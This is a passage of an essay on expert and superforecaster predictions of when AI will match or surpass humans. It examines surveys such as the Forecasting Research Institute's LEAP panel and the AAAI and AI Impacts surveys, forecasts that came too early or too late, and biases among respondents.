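The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, comes closer to asking whether AI will surpass humans. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions computer scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

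The panel's definition of AGI is much less demanding than surpassing humans at every task. An AGI has to outperform 90% of the professionals in each mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet this definition without being able to cook a meal or match the best lawyers. The experts still give a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century, so they should put the chance of machines surpassing the best person at every task by 2100 below 80%.

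The answers also depend on what people expect the rest of the panel to say. A similar question caused confusion in 2025, when *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20%.

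### Doubts about current methods, and a question about consciousness

In a survey published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, questioned 475 people. TechSpot reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. This result is less sceptical than it sounds, because it concerns only one route to AGI.

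This question is about one method. Someone can be sure that machines will eventually surpass people and also that this will take a new idea, as Byrnes is. The AAAI also convened a panel of 24 researchers, who said that current systems lacked long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for particular episodes, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Engineers might add these features, which don't require anything special in the human brain. The survey also came before the leading systems learned to master unfamiliar games and solve famous open problems in mathematics.

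*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected forecasts from experts, including Chalmers and Byrnes, about digital minds (computer systems that have experiences). The forecasts are about consciousness, not performance, so they neither support nor weaken the argument.

### Forecasts that came too early

The founders of AI research expected success much sooner than it came. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

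These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are weaker evidence against the claim that machines will eventually surpass people, since a prediction can fail only because its date was too early, as Simon and Newell's prediction about chess did. But a defender of the argument can't treat every missed date as a delay, because long failure at a task should slowly lower anyone's confidence that machines can do it.

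More recent experts have also been too hopeful about some things. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in the later surveys and found that 15 had moved further into the future. Experts also came to expect truck driving, surgery and retail sales to be automated later than they had predicted in 2016.

### Forecasts that came too late

Since 2023, several forecasts have erred in the other direction, predicting progress too late. The experts had given AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem by 2050, but in 2026 Astra solved ten open problems and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The LEAP experts were much closer, but still too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened about a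 year after the forecast.

AI's progress in programming was just as fast. The panel's median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before that survey finished, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

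A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 allows for an earlier date, so one early success doesn't prove it wrong. Several early successes in a row suggest that experts underestimated recent progress. But these successes all come from mathematics and programming, so they don't show that experts have been too cautious about nursing or plumbing.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades (by 2040), but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance that AGI, defined less demandingly than Chalmers's human-level AI, will exist by 2039.

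### Who answers the surveys

Early surveys drew heavily on enthusiasts. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the respondents had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the ability to do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person.

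This makes it risky to infer a trend from the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates, from an even chance by mid-century in Müller and Bostrom's survey to an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. But the date moved later between the first two of these surveys, and the definition also became stricter. The only clear shift is between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

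AI Impacts took more care. It kept its invitation vague so that people would not take part because of their opinions, and it compared a sample of those who replied with a sample of those who did not. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This makes bias less of a concern, but it also means that many answers were quick guesses. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, compared with 44 for each of LEAP's first three surveys.

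Money is another possible source of bias. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Company leaders have products to sell, and LEAP's experts expected much slower progress than those leaders had predicted. But people with a financial interest can still be right, and progress in mathematics and programming turned out to be faster than the experts forecast.

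### Is an AI expert an expert forecaster?

Building AI systems and predicting their future are different skills. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that experts in many fields have predicted poorly. Averaging many forecasts can cancel out individual errors, but not an error that most respondents share, such as forgetting the hardest tasks.

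In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, so neither expert knowledge nor general forecasting skill gave a clear advantage. Superforecasters and AI experts now give nearly the same answer about AGI, which is slightly reassuring, though both groups read the same news.

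A good short-term record may not help us choose between long-term forecasts either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted AI's 2025 achievements about equally well. Although their forecasts for the next year's benchmarks were similar, they disagreed about how much would remain to be done after machines had passed those benchmarks.
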